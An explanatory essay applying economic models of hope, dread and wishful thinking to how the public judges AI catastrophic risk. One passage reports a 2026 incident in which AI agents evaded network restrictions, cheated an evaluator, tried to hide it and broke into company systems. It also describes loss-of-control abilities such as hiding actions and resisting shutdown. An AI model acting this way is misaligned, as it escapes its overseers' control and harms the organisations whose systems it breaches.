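# Anticipatory utility and hopeful stories about AI risk

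## The question and the argument in five premises

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress that people feel now because of what they expect later. For example, people may enjoy a holiday for weeks before it starts or dread an operation long before it happens. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy developed a formal theory of these feelings in 2001, and others have since used the idea to explain why people hold comforting beliefs, avoid bad news and find some political stories more appealing than others.

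Anticipatory utility seems to apply naturally to artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill a great many people or leave humans without control over their future, which is unpleasant to expect. If people enjoy hope and dislike dread, they may favour accounts of AI in which all turns out well, and politicians, companies and journalists may provide them. The public would then hear less about the danger than the evidence warrants. This suspicion is plausible, but it depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false.

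### What the risk is

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some catastrophes would involve deliberate misuse, such as using an AI system to help make a biological weapon. The most disputed route is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines this as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require three things at once. The systems would have to be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. They would also have to tend to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them somewhere with enough access to do harm.

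The tendency can arise even if no one intends harm. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and the system may learn a goal that earns the reward but differs from the one they intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned.

Other bodies define loss of control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively hand over control, without any AI system trying to take it from them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, uses a less demanding definition. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A brief and harmless episode could meet that definition. Two people who give very different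 odds of "losing control" may therefore be thinking of different events.

### Why nobody can settle its size

Experts disagree even when they mean the same event. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, writes that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Bengio and colleagues report that sceptics think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two sides disagree about machines that do not exist yet and about how people will use them.

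Past cases would normally narrow such a dispute. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction through AI has no such class. They contrast it with asteroid impacts. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because size and frequency are related in a regular way. Nobody has a comparable rule for extrapolating from small AI failures to large ones.

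People have tried substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the upheaval of the industrial revolution, but the answer depends heavily on which substitute they use. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and got chances of human extinction through AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that figure would be about current technology, and the worry is about later systems.

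The passing of time also does little to settle the disagreement. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. Suppose that on the gloomy view catastrophe comes only with far more capable systems, so the chance of a quiet year now, one without catastrophe, is 99.9%, while on the cheerful view it is 100%. A quiet year then multiplies the odds on the gloomy view by 0.999. Someone who began at one in ten stays very close to that, as does someone who began at one in a thousand. The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* builds on this point and adds that a striking event may push the two further apart. For example, if an AI system finds many security holes, one observer sees evidence that AI abilities are growing faster than our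 control over them, and another sees a warning that will finally make regulators act.

That goes too far if it means that nothing observable bears on the risk. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats it as a real instance of one possible route to loss of control. The incident makes the sceptics' case harder to defend, since some of the behaviour they doubted has now occurred outside a staged experiment. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it declines to take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems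 will stay controllable. People stopped these agents, but that doesn't show they could stop more capable ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Governments cannot simply wait for better evidence. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to be used, while Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. People must therefore form a view of AI while the evidence is still compatible with a wide range of views, and their wishes could influence which one they adopt.

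### Expected utility, and what anticipation adds

The standard economic rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule in the eighteenth century, along with the idea that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

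*Choice and the relative pleasure of consequences* (2000) illustrates the rule with a choice between $10 for sure and a 10% chance of $100. Both are worth $10 on average. For a woman who owns $100, the sure $10 raises utility by ln(110) − ln(100), or about 0.095, and the gamble raises it by 0.1 × (ln(200) − ln(100)), or about 0.069, so she takes the sure $10.

In this calculation, the probability only guides her choice, so a mistaken one can make that choice worse but never, on average, better. If expecting something is itself pleasant, the probability also affects how much she enjoys the wait. Suppose the woman already holds the gamble as a ticket for Saturday's draw that she cannot sell, and that during the week she enjoys the prospect by half as much as the gain she expects. If she believes the true chance of 10%, she gets 0.035 from the week and an average of 0.069 from Saturday, about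 0.104 in total. If she convinces herself that the chance is 20%, she gets 0.069 from the week and the same average from Saturday, so her mistaken belief makes her better off, with a total of about 0.139.

Suppose a neighbour offers her $10 for the ticket on Monday. If she believes the true chance, she sells and gets a total of 0.143 from the money and the pleasure of expecting it. If she believes the inflated chance, she refuses and ends the week at 0.139. The cost of error, meaning what a person loses by acting on a false belief, is slightly larger than the extra pleasure. Dread works the same way with the sign reversed. It hurts before the event, and assigning the event a lower probability relieves it.

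Most citizens are in roughly the same position with AI as the woman with the ticket she cannot sell. Their opinion of the danger hardly affects whether it happens, so a comforting mistake does them little harm. A minister who decides on safety rules is closer to the woman's position when the neighbour makes an offer, because acting on a mistake could do more harm, although mostly to other people.

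### The five premises

The argument that hope distorts what the public hears about AI runs as follows.

1. Expectations are themselves pleasant or painful.
2. People therefore shade their beliefs toward good outcomes.
3. On public questions, they choose among causal stories by the hope each gives.
4. Stories that AI will go well give the most hope.
5. Those who address the public supply what it prefers, and so understate the risk.

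The "therefore" in premise 2 leaves out a step. Wishful thinking is believing that an outcome is more likely than the evidence warrants because one would like it to be true, and people do not always do this. A man can dread a diagnosis and still believe it, and some people expect the worst on purpose so that nothing can disappoint them.

Premise 3 moves from single probabilities to causal stories. A causal story links an action or policy to an outcome through an account of what causes what. Economists call this a narrative. The premise comes from *A Model of Competing Narratives*, in which Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) assume that people are "drawn to hopeful narratives". The closest formal model to premise 5 is in Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, where news media choose their output to maximise the audience's anticipatory utility. Neither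 model is about AI. Premise 4 introduces AI, and its wording is ambiguous because AI can "go well" for quite different reasons.

### Two ways to be hopeful and one way not to be

Here are two invented stories. In the engineers' story, AI systems are machines, and engineers fix machines as faults turn up. Each new system will have faults, somebody will notice them while they are small, and a better system will follow. The chance of catastrophe is about one in a thousand whatever governments do, so governments should enjoy the new medicines and let the companies build.

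In the treaty story, companies are racing to build systems that nobody will be able to switch off. If the race goes on, the chance of catastrophe is one in three. If the leading countries agree to inspect the largest data centres and to halt any project that fails a safety test, the chance drops to one in a thousand, and the medicines arrive a few years later.

A pessimist might answer with a runaway story in which the race is too profitable to stop, some country will always cheat on the treaty, and the chance is one in three with or without it.

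| Story | Chance of catastrophe on the present course | Chance if people adopt the story's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' story | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Treaty story | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Runaway story | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

A hopeful story is a causal story under which people expect a good outcome if they adopt the policy attached to it. The engineers' story and the treaty story are about equally hopeful, because someone who believes either one and expects its policy to go through expects the same odds of a good outcome. Only the engineers' story is also reassuring, meaning that the danger in it is small whatever anyone does. Politicians do tell stories like the treaty story. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British leader Andy Burnham warns that the world is nearing "a dangerous tipping point" and offers an international agreement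 on human control as the way to avoid disaster.

The runaway story is fatalistic, meaning that its outcome does not depend on what people do. Taken literally, this definition also covers a happy ending that nobody could spoil, and the engineers' story comes close to one. Only fatalism about a bad outcome matters for the argument, because it leaves a listener with dread and no policy that would relieve it.

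Whether premise 5 follows depends on which of the two hopeful stories the public prefers. If people who want hope prefer the engineers' story, those who cater to them will play down the danger. If they prefer the treaty story, those who cater to them will describe the danger fully and may even overstate it, though they are more likely to exaggerate the remedy, such as how many countries would sign or how well inspection would work. A love of hope alone does not favour the engineers' story. People would need another reason to prefer it, such as the burdens of the treaty or doubt that anyone will ever adopt it.

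### Why people believe something, and whether it is true

Even if all five premises hold, it does not follow that AI is dangerous. A nervous passenger may believe that her plane will land safely because she cannot bear the alternative, and planes nearly always do land safely. The other passengers should give her confidence no weight, since she would feel it even on a faulty plane, but they should not count it against the plane either. Similarly, if every optimist about AI turned out to be moved by hope, the risk should still be judged from the evidence about abilities, training and safeguards.

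The same holds for pessimism about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in some circles a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment, and that people who already believe AI will transform the world are the most likely to work on it. They may be right about this, and the risk may still be high.

The word "understate" in premise 5 still needs a standard of comparison, and the true probability cannot serve because nobody knows it. One usable standard is the speaker's own opinion. A minister who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but in public speaks only of challenges to manage, understates the risk whatever its real size. Wishful thinking can also be detected without knowing the right answer. If people who would gain from an outcome think it more likely than people who would lose by it, and the two groups saw the same evidence and do not otherwise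 differ, then wishes have influenced somebody's belief.

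## Caplin and Leahy's model of hope and anxiety

Premise 1, that expectations are themselves pleasant or painful, is an old idea in economics. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation as part of utility. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought that people store goods for the future largely to enjoy looking forward to them. He also noticed that the pleasure of anticipating a holiday grows slowly while the holiday is weeks away, then faster until the day before departure.

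Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, revived the idea with a survey of 30 undergraduates. He asked how much they would pay now to obtain or avoid various things, either immediately or after delays of up to ten years. Their answers about money fitted the standard theory that people want good things soon and bad things late. But they would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid an electric shock in one or ten years than to avoid one now.

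To explain this, Loewenstein counts savouring (the pleasure of looking forward to something) and its opposite, dread, as well as the value of the event itself. Both are stronger the more intense the event will be, the nearer it is, and the more vividly the person can imagine it. Putting off the kiss therefore gives three days of savouring, while putting off the shock only prolongs the dread.

Answers about imaginary shocks are weak evidence, but Loewenstein cites experiments with real shocks that had similar results. There is also evidence of pleasant anticipation from outside the laboratory. *Waiting for Merlot* (2014) reports that people get value from looking forward to a purchase, and more when they are buying an experience than a possession. The paper used questionnaires about planned purchases and a large study that sampled people's experiences in daily life.

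In Loewenstein's model, the kiss and the shock are certain to happen. Hope and anxiety are feelings about things that may not happen, so a theory of them has to include probabilities.

### States of mind as prizes

Caplin and Leahy (2001) supply such a theory in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*. Their model has two periods. In the first, a person doesn't yet know how things will turn out, like a patient waiting for a blood test result. In the second, she learns the outcome and lives with it.

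Caplin and Leahy begin by replacing the material prizes of ordinary expected utility theory, such as money or health, with states of mind. A patient who waits calmly and then recovers receives a different prize from one who waits in terror and then recovers, even though their health is the same.

They then need a rule that links the patient's situation to her state of mind. The rule takes what happens to her in the first period, c₁, and the probabilities she assigns at that time to the possible outcomes of the second, p. It gives her state of mind while she waits, x₁:

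x₁ = φ(c₁, p)

The function φ can take many forms. One patient's anxiety may rise steadily with the chance of illness, while another's may stay low until illness is nearly certain. The theory does not specify which form is right, so anyone who applies it has to find out which one applies or assume one.

Utility adds up over the two periods. In a simple version, where nothing remains to anticipate once the outcome is known, the total is

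U = u₁(x₁) + E[u₂(c₂)]

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes c₂, weighted by their probabilities. The woman with the unsellable lottery ticket fits this formula. Her week of looking forward contributed 0.035 through the first term, and Saturday's draw contributed an average of 0.069 through the second.

Finally, Caplin and Leahy keep the substitution axiom of ordinary theory. If someone prefers A to B, she must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. This axiom justifies multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding them up. In ordinary theory, A, B and C are material prizes, so if a raffle pays out on Saturday, a person has no reason to care whether she learns the result on Monday or on Saturday, because her chance of the money is the same. If the prizes are states of mind, a week of suspense followed by a win differs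 from a week of certainty followed by a win, so she can obey the axiom and still prefer one date to the other.

People in the model have trouble keeping to their plans. Suppose a climber will choose between two routes on Saturday. The easy route is worth 5 to her. The hard route is worth 7 on average, but if she expects to climb it, her fear during the week takes away 3. On Monday the easy route looks better, by 5 to 4, so she plans to take it. By Saturday the week is over, so she compares 7 with 5 and takes the hard route. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency. She can foresee it on Monday, so she feels the fear despite her plan and ends up with 4. On Monday she would give up as much as 1 for anything that bound her to the easy route, such as a guide who refuses to lead her up the hard one.

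Caplin and Leahy's own example is investors, who live with uncertainty for as long as they hold risky assets and may want compensation for it. In *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) asks whether this could explain the equity premium, the extra return that shares have historically paid over safe bonds.

### The people in the model are not optimists

In Caplin and Leahy's model, people who enjoy hope still hold the probabilities that the evidence supports, and they revise them by Bayes' rule when they learn something. A patient may wish that her chance of illness were 5%, but if the evidence points to 10%, her state of mind depends on 10%. She can choose what to do, and whether and when to find out if she is ill. Some later economists add the assumption that people can also choose their beliefs.

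Refusing information does not make her an optimist either. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and declines to read a report on it still puts the chance at 10%. If the danger is real, she is calmer than the report would have left her, but if it is not, she is more worried than she needs to be.

She also can't make herself more optimistic on average by choosing a newspaper that favors good news. Suppose a newspaper always prints an all-clear when there is no danger, but when there is danger it prints a warning half the time and an all-clear the other half. A reader who knows this and starts with a 10% estimate of danger will see the all-clear 95% of the time, which will lower her estimate to about 5.3%. The other 5% of the time, she will see a warning and raise her estimate to 100%. Her average estimate is still 10%, and she would have to forget how the newspaper works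 for it to be lower.

So premise 1 can be true even if premise 2, that people bias their beliefs toward good outcomes, is false. The 2001 model does offer an explanation of information avoidance, which means declining free and useful information because knowing it would be unpleasant.

### Whether to hear a warning about AI

Suppose a woman believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and can do nothing about it. To keep the arithmetic easy, imagine that a report due tomorrow will settle whether the catastrophe is coming. Her distress ranges from 0, when she is sure of safety, to 1, when she is sure of catastrophe.

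If she reads the report, there is a 10% chance that her distress goes to 1 and a 90% chance that it goes to 0. Her expected distress is therefore 0.10, whatever she feels at the probabilities in between. If she does not read it, her estimate stays at 10%, so whether reading would lower her expected distress depends on how much distress a 10% chance causes her.

| Distress at probability p | Without the report | Average with the report | What she does |
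|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 0.01 | 0.10 | Avoids it |
| √p | 0.32 | 0.10 | Reads it |
| p | 0.10 | 0.10 | Does not care |

With the square, a small chance barely troubles her and certainty is terrible, so she would rather not find out. With the square root, even a small chance causes much of the distress, so she would rather find out, because she gains more from a likely all-clear than she loses from an unlikely confirmation. Mathematicians call the first curve convex and the second concave. Economists often plot utility against the chance of the good outcome instead, which swaps the labels, so concave utility goes with avoiding information.

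Caplin thinks the first pattern is common in medicine, where people "can live with average beliefs, not with bad truths". He also shows that it can arise when feelings are proportional to probability. Suppose the woman's hope equals her chance of a good outcome, now 0.9. In the 90% case the report raises her hope by 0.1, and in the 10% case it lowers her hope by 0.9. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both 0.09, so they cancel out. She will then avoid the report if she thinks having lived in hope matters most when things end badly, and read it if she would mind more having worried for nothing.

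Real reports on AI settle far less than this one. Suppose a report is equally likely to lower her estimate from 10% to 5% or raise it to 15%. If her distress is the square of her estimate, reading the report raises her expected distress from 0.01 to 0.0125, which is 1/36 of the earlier increase. If her distress is the square root, it falls only from 0.316 to 0.305. Boredom would therefore explain skipping such a report about as well as dread would.

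### When she can do something about it

So far the woman has been unable to act on the news. Suppose that if she learns catastrophe is coming, she can take a step that halves its chance, and that the catastrophe itself would mean a loss of 1 on top of the distress of expecting it. Under the squared curve, which makes her most reluctant to know, staying ignorant means a loss of 0.01 in distress and an average of 0.10 from the catastrophe, or 0.11 in all. If she reads the report and acts on bad news, her distress after bad news is 0.5² = 0.25, which averages 0.025, and the expected loss from the catastrophe falls to 0.05. Her total is 0.075, so she reads it. If she could not act, her total from reading it would be 0.20, more than the 0.11 from staying ignorant.

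A citizen who cannot affect AI policy is in the second situation, while a minister may be in the first. The same distaste for bad news could therefore keep the citizen from reading a report that the minister would want to read.

People may also choose to learn only part of the truth. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, analyse a simple version of Caplin and Leahy's model in which a person chooses how accurate her information will be. More accurate information helps her choose the right action, but she dislikes bad news more than she likes good news. Depending on how strong this aversion is and how much harm a wrong action would do, she may want full, partial or no information. She chooses partial information only if her aversion is mild but not negligible and a wrong action would do little harm. For example, she might ask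 her doctor about her family history but turn down the test.

Experiments support the importance of a remedy. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews an experiment on genetic testing by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi. Between 33% and 47% of people were willing to take the test when no treatment existed, and between 80% and 93% when one did. The prevalence of the disease and the accuracy of the test made no difference. If the same holds for AI, people should be more willing to listen to the treaty story, in which inspections can prevent disaster, than to the runaway story, in which nothing can.

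### Attention and bare possibility

A warning can also hurt by making someone think more about a danger she already knew about. Suppose the woman's distress equals the probability, so she would otherwise be indifferent to reading the report. If reading it makes her think about AI twice as much, and her distress doubles with her attention, her expected distress rises from 0.10 to 0.20. This gives her a reason to avoid the report that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, and she would have the same reason to avoid a warning that told her nothing new.

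Something like this happens with investments. Golman and colleagues report that investors log in to their accounts repeatedly at weekends more often when the market has risen, although the market is closed and a second look reveals nothing new. They also describe an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people were more likely to avoid finding out whether they would get electric shocks if they could distract themselves with a quiz. But attention can also draw people toward information. In the experiments in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021), people sought information more when it seemed important, when the question was fresh in their minds and when they expected the answer to be favourable.

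Caplin and Leahy also remark that anxiety may depend more on whether a bad outcome is possible than on how probable it is. In the extreme case, a person feels full distress at any chance above zero. If she put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, she would badly want a report that could rule it out, since it would cut her expected distress from 1 to 0.10. But a report that lowered her estimate to 5% would do nothing for her. If she had never thought about AI catastrophe, she would go from no distress to full distress the first time she took the idea seriously. Neither the engineers' story nor the treaty story would comfort her, because both leave a chance of one in a thousand, and only a flat denial would help. Few people are probably that extreme, but the closer someone is to this case, the less an honest estimate can reassure her.

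### Shocks, genes and hospital patients

Caplin and Leahy draw their evidence from psychology and medicine, where researchers had offered people unpleasant information and watched what they did with it.

In a 1972 experiment by Averill and Rosenn, people who expected an electric shock could either listen for a warning signal or distract themselves with music. Some preferred distraction, which would make no sense if information could only help. In a similar experiment, *Coping with Impending Stress* (1979), people generally preferred to watch for the cues, especially when they could avoid the shock. But watching made them more agitated, as measured by their own reports and the electrical activity of their skin, and this effect was strongest when they could not avoid the shock. A person may therefore want to hear a warning because she can use it or is curious, not necessarily because she expects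 to feel better. Similarly, someone who reads every report on AI risk may be making herself miserable.

Lerman and colleagues offered genetic test results to members of families with a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The results showed whether each person had inherited the mutation responsible, and could have guided decisions about screening and prevention. According to Barigozzi and Levaggi, 46% of the people whose blood was tested refused to receive their results.

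It is less clear that declining protected them. *Psychological outcomes and risk perception after genetic testing and counselling*, a systematic review, reports that among people who had reported high stress about cancer at the start and then declined, depression rose from 26% before testing to 47% a month later. Among similarly stressed people who took the result, depression fell in those without the mutation and did not change in those with it. These people chose for themselves whether to know, so those who declined may have been heading for depression anyway. Still, they did not get the peace of mind that someone avoiding the result on purpose would expect.

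The most frightened people do not always avoid the result. CancerNetwork's *Women Who Seek BRCA1 Testing May Be More Distressed and Psychologically Vulnerable* describes a study of 149 people offered results for one of these genes. Of these, 42% declined, but those with the most symptoms of stress were the most likely to ask. People with the square-root curve would behave this way, since their uncertainty already hurts them.

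Prolonged hope can also be unpleasant. Golman and colleagues describe a study of patients whose bowel operations were either permanent or potentially reversible. After one week, the patients who might have theirs reversed were slightly happier. Over six months they grew more miserable, while the patients with permanent operations, who had nothing to wait for, adapted and became about as happy as the general population. An account of anticipation that treats hope as a pleasure and bad news as a pain leaves out this effect.

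People may differ in how much they can bear to know. Miller and Mangan (1983), in *Interacting Effects of Information and Coping Style in Adapting to Gynecologic Stress*, divided 40 women awaiting a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, into "monitors", who look for information under threat, and "blunters", who avoid it. Half of each group received extensive information about the procedure and half received the usual small amount. Patients given little information reported less agitation overall, but on physiological measures, monitors were calmer with more information and blunters with less. In Caplin and Leahy's terms, the two groups have different functions φ, and a doctor who tells all patients the same amount will distress some of them needlessly.

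A larger test partly supported matching information to coping style. In *Matching intra-procedural information with coping style reduces psychophysiological arousal*, Kola, Walsh and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 117 women to watch live video of their own colposcopy, watch nature scenes through a headset or have the usual care. Among women who scored low on monitoring, blood pressure fell with the nature scenes and rose with the live video. Among those who scored high, it fell with both the live video and the usual care. But the high monitors showed fewer outward signs of distress with the nature scenes than with the live video or the usual care, the opposite of what matching would predict. The groups were small, and the researchers took only one blood pressure reading before the examination and one during it. The study supports the claim that people react differently to information,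 but it does not support a simple rule for deciding who should get it.

### Which news people avoid

All this evidence supports premise 1 and shows that some people will give up useful information to protect how they feel. The evidence about which news they avoid fits Caplin and Leahy's model less well. Golman and colleagues report that women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are stable or disappearing. People seem to avoid news because they expect it to be bad.

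*Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) proves that models of this type have trouble explaining such choices, as long as people update by Bayes' rule. In these models, two people who want opposite things can have exactly the same attitude to information. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a factory will close. A worker dreads this, with distress p², where p is the probability of closure. A neighbour who hates the noise looks forward to it, with pleasure 2p − p². If both learn the truth, the worker's expected distress rises from 0.01 to 0.10, and the neighbour's expected pleasure falls from 0.19 to 0.10. Each loses 0.09, so they are equally keen to avoid the news. Their attitude to information depends only on how their feelings curve as p changes.

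They also show that no curve can produce a pattern that seems natural, in which a patient always prefers the more accurate of two tests when she is fairly sure she is well, and always prefers the less accurate one when she is fairly sure she is ill. Even a patient who is almost sure she is ill could get a result that makes her almost sure she is well, so her attitude to tests depends on the whole curve and not just on the part near her present belief. Golman and colleagues make the broader objection that in such models a dislike of information does not depend on people's prior beliefs. That is too strong if the only choice is between knowing everything and knowing nothing, because a curve that bends one way at low probabilities and the other way at high ones can make someone accept a perfect test when she is hopeful and refuse it when she is afraid.

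Eliaz and Spiegler consider three solutions: stop averaging utilities by probability, let a person's earlier belief affect how she feels about her new one, or give up Bayes' rule. They argue for the last, which would allow a frightened patient to read her test result and not believe it.

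## From enjoying a prospect to believing in it

Premise 2, that people shade their beliefs toward good outcomes, requires that people be able to disbelieve bad news. People in Caplin and Leahy's 2001 model can't, so several economists have added the assumption that people can distort their own beliefs.

Under this assumption, people who enjoy expecting good things would all be certain of health, wealth and a long life unless something limited their optimism. Four well-known models of wishful thinking each include a different limit. The difference matters for AI because a limit that keeps a worker realistic about her own job may not keep a voter realistic about the end of the world.

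### Workers who play down the danger

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens consider workers in a hazardous industry. A worker there lives with fear, which she can reduce by telling herself that an accident is unlikely. This belief may harm her later, when safety equipment becomes available and she sees no reason to buy it. As Caplin and Leahy (2016) explain in a draft of *Wishful Thinking*, Akerlof and Dickens include no penalty for the self-deception itself. In their model, the worker cannot overestimate the danger, and only the harm from bad decisions discourages her from underestimating it.

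Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10%, an accident costs her 50, and equipment that prevents it costs 3. She will buy the equipment only if she puts the chance at 6% or more, since 6% of 50 is 3. Suppose also that her fear is as bad for her as losing 20 times the probability she believes in. If she believes the truth, she loses 2 to fear and 3 on equipment, or 5 in all. If she believes 6%, she loses 1.2 to fear and 3 on equipment, or 4.2. If she believes there is no danger, she has no fear but loses an average of 5 to accidents. She is therefore best off believing 6%.

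A more timid worker, whose loss from fear is 50 times the probability she believes, would lose 6 by believing the risk is 6% but still only 5 by believing there is no danger. She therefore chooses complete denial and works without protection. Any belief between zero and 6% would be worse than denial, because she would have some fear and no equipment. Caplin and Leahy note that the model tends to produce all-or-nothing solutions. Akerlof and Dickens used the model to justify government rules on workplace safety.

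### A small bias costs almost nothing

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2004) generalize the trade-off. In their model, a person starts life with the beliefs that will make her happiest on average, counting both what she looks forward to and what actually happens. She then updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts on them. The average uses the true probabilities, so it includes the harm from decisions based on false beliefs.

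They find that the best belief is usually somewhat optimistic. Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding how much stock to order. If she overestimates her chance of a good season by x, she gains x in pleasant anticipation and loses 5x² by ordering too much. With an error of 0.01, she gains 0.01 and loses only 0.0005. Her net gain is largest at an error of 0.1, where she gains 0.1 and loses 0.05, and it falls to zero at 0.2. The loss starts so small because, near the ideal order, a little more or less stock hardly affects her profit. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order.

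If she has nothing to decide, the loss disappears, and so does almost every limit on her optimism. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, she still can't believe that an impossible event might happen, but she can be certain that a possible one won't. A citizen who can do nothing about AI would then be certain that no catastrophe will come. That conclusion is too strong, since some people worry a great deal about dangers they cannot affect. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that beliefs may be tied to reality in other ways, and suggest adding a penalty for beliefs that stray from it.

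In their model, people are optimistic about their own position, which can make them pessimistic about everyone else's. In one example, identical investors can buy a risky asset or bet against it, and the true chance that it does well is 75%. 78% of the investors come to believe the chance is 82% and buy, while the other 22% come to believe it is 38% and bet against it, so both groups look forward to winning. Beliefs about extinction can't split this way, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it happens. If people's wishes about the outcome bias their beliefs about extinction, they should bias everyone's in the same direction, so researchers cannot detect the bias by comparing those who would gain with those who would lose.

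### A price for leaving the evidence

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in a later version of *Wishful Thinking*, add a kind of penalty that Brunnermeier and Parker left out. The penalty grows with the distance between a person's belief and an objective observer's. Experience rarely settles a question, so several beliefs may be plausible, but a belief is harder to justify the further it is from the evidence. The objective belief could be that of an unbiased expert, whom the person understands but knows to be fallible, or mainstream opinion where experts disagree.

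Suppose there is one good outcome and one bad one. Let p be the objective chance of the bad outcome, and q the chance she believes. Let g be the utility gap, meaning how much worse it feels to be sure of the bad outcome than of the good one. Believing q then costs her qg in dread, plus a penalty for leaving the evidence:

(1/θ) × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. θ measures how easily she can distort her beliefs. When θ is zero she cannot distort them at all, and as θ grows without limit she can believe whatever she likes.

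She chooses the q that makes the sum of dread and penalty as small as possible. Lowering q a little reduces her dread at the rate g. It raises the penalty at the rate (1/θ) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]. At the best q the two rates are equal, so

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − θg

and, taking exponentials of both sides,

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(−θg)

Wishful thinking therefore multiplies the objective odds of the bad outcome by exp(−θg). If θg is 1, this factor is 0.37. A 50% risk has odds of 1 to 1, which become 0.37 to 1, or a 27% chance.

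| Objective risk | Believed risk if θg = 1 | Believed risk if θg = 2 | Believed risk if θg = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.14% | 1 in 2.2 million |

Caplin and Leahy stress that wishful thinking is strongest when the outcome is uncertain, and that it is "not magical thinking", since an impossible event stays impossible. They are right if the effect is measured in percentage points. With θg at 1, a 50% risk falls by 23 points and a 1% risk by only 0.6. But as a proportion, the 1% risk falls by almost two thirds and the 50% risk by a little under half. The proportion matters more for a rare catastrophe, because a regulator who believed the lower figure, and compared the price of a safety measure with the harm it should prevent, would be willing to spend only about 37% of what the evidence justifies.

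The same formula can lead people to put things off. In Caplin and Leahy's example, a task costs a person 1 if she does it today. If she waits, it will cost 0.5 if she is free later and 2 if she is busy. The two are equally likely, so waiting costs 1.25 on average. With θ at 1, she raises her estimate of the chance that she will be free from 50% to 82%, so she expects waiting to cost 0.77 and puts the task off. Waiting attracts her because its cost is uncertain, so she can hope it will be low. A government that could either regulate AI now or wait for a more convenient moment might make the same mistake.

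We can also use the formula to examine whether hope makes people deny a danger or trust in a remedy. Suppose someone starts with the treaty story, in which the chance of catastrophe is one in three if the race goes on. Suppose also that the evidence gives the treaty a 50% chance of adoption and, for simplicity, that the treaty would remove the danger entirely. With θg at 1, her estimate of the chance that countries will adopt it rises from 50% to 56%, while her estimate of the danger without it falls from 33% to 16%. Hope therefore makes her underestimate the danger much more than it makes her overestimate the treaty's chance of adoption. This result applies to someone adjusting the probabilities within one story, and choosing between whole stories may work differently.

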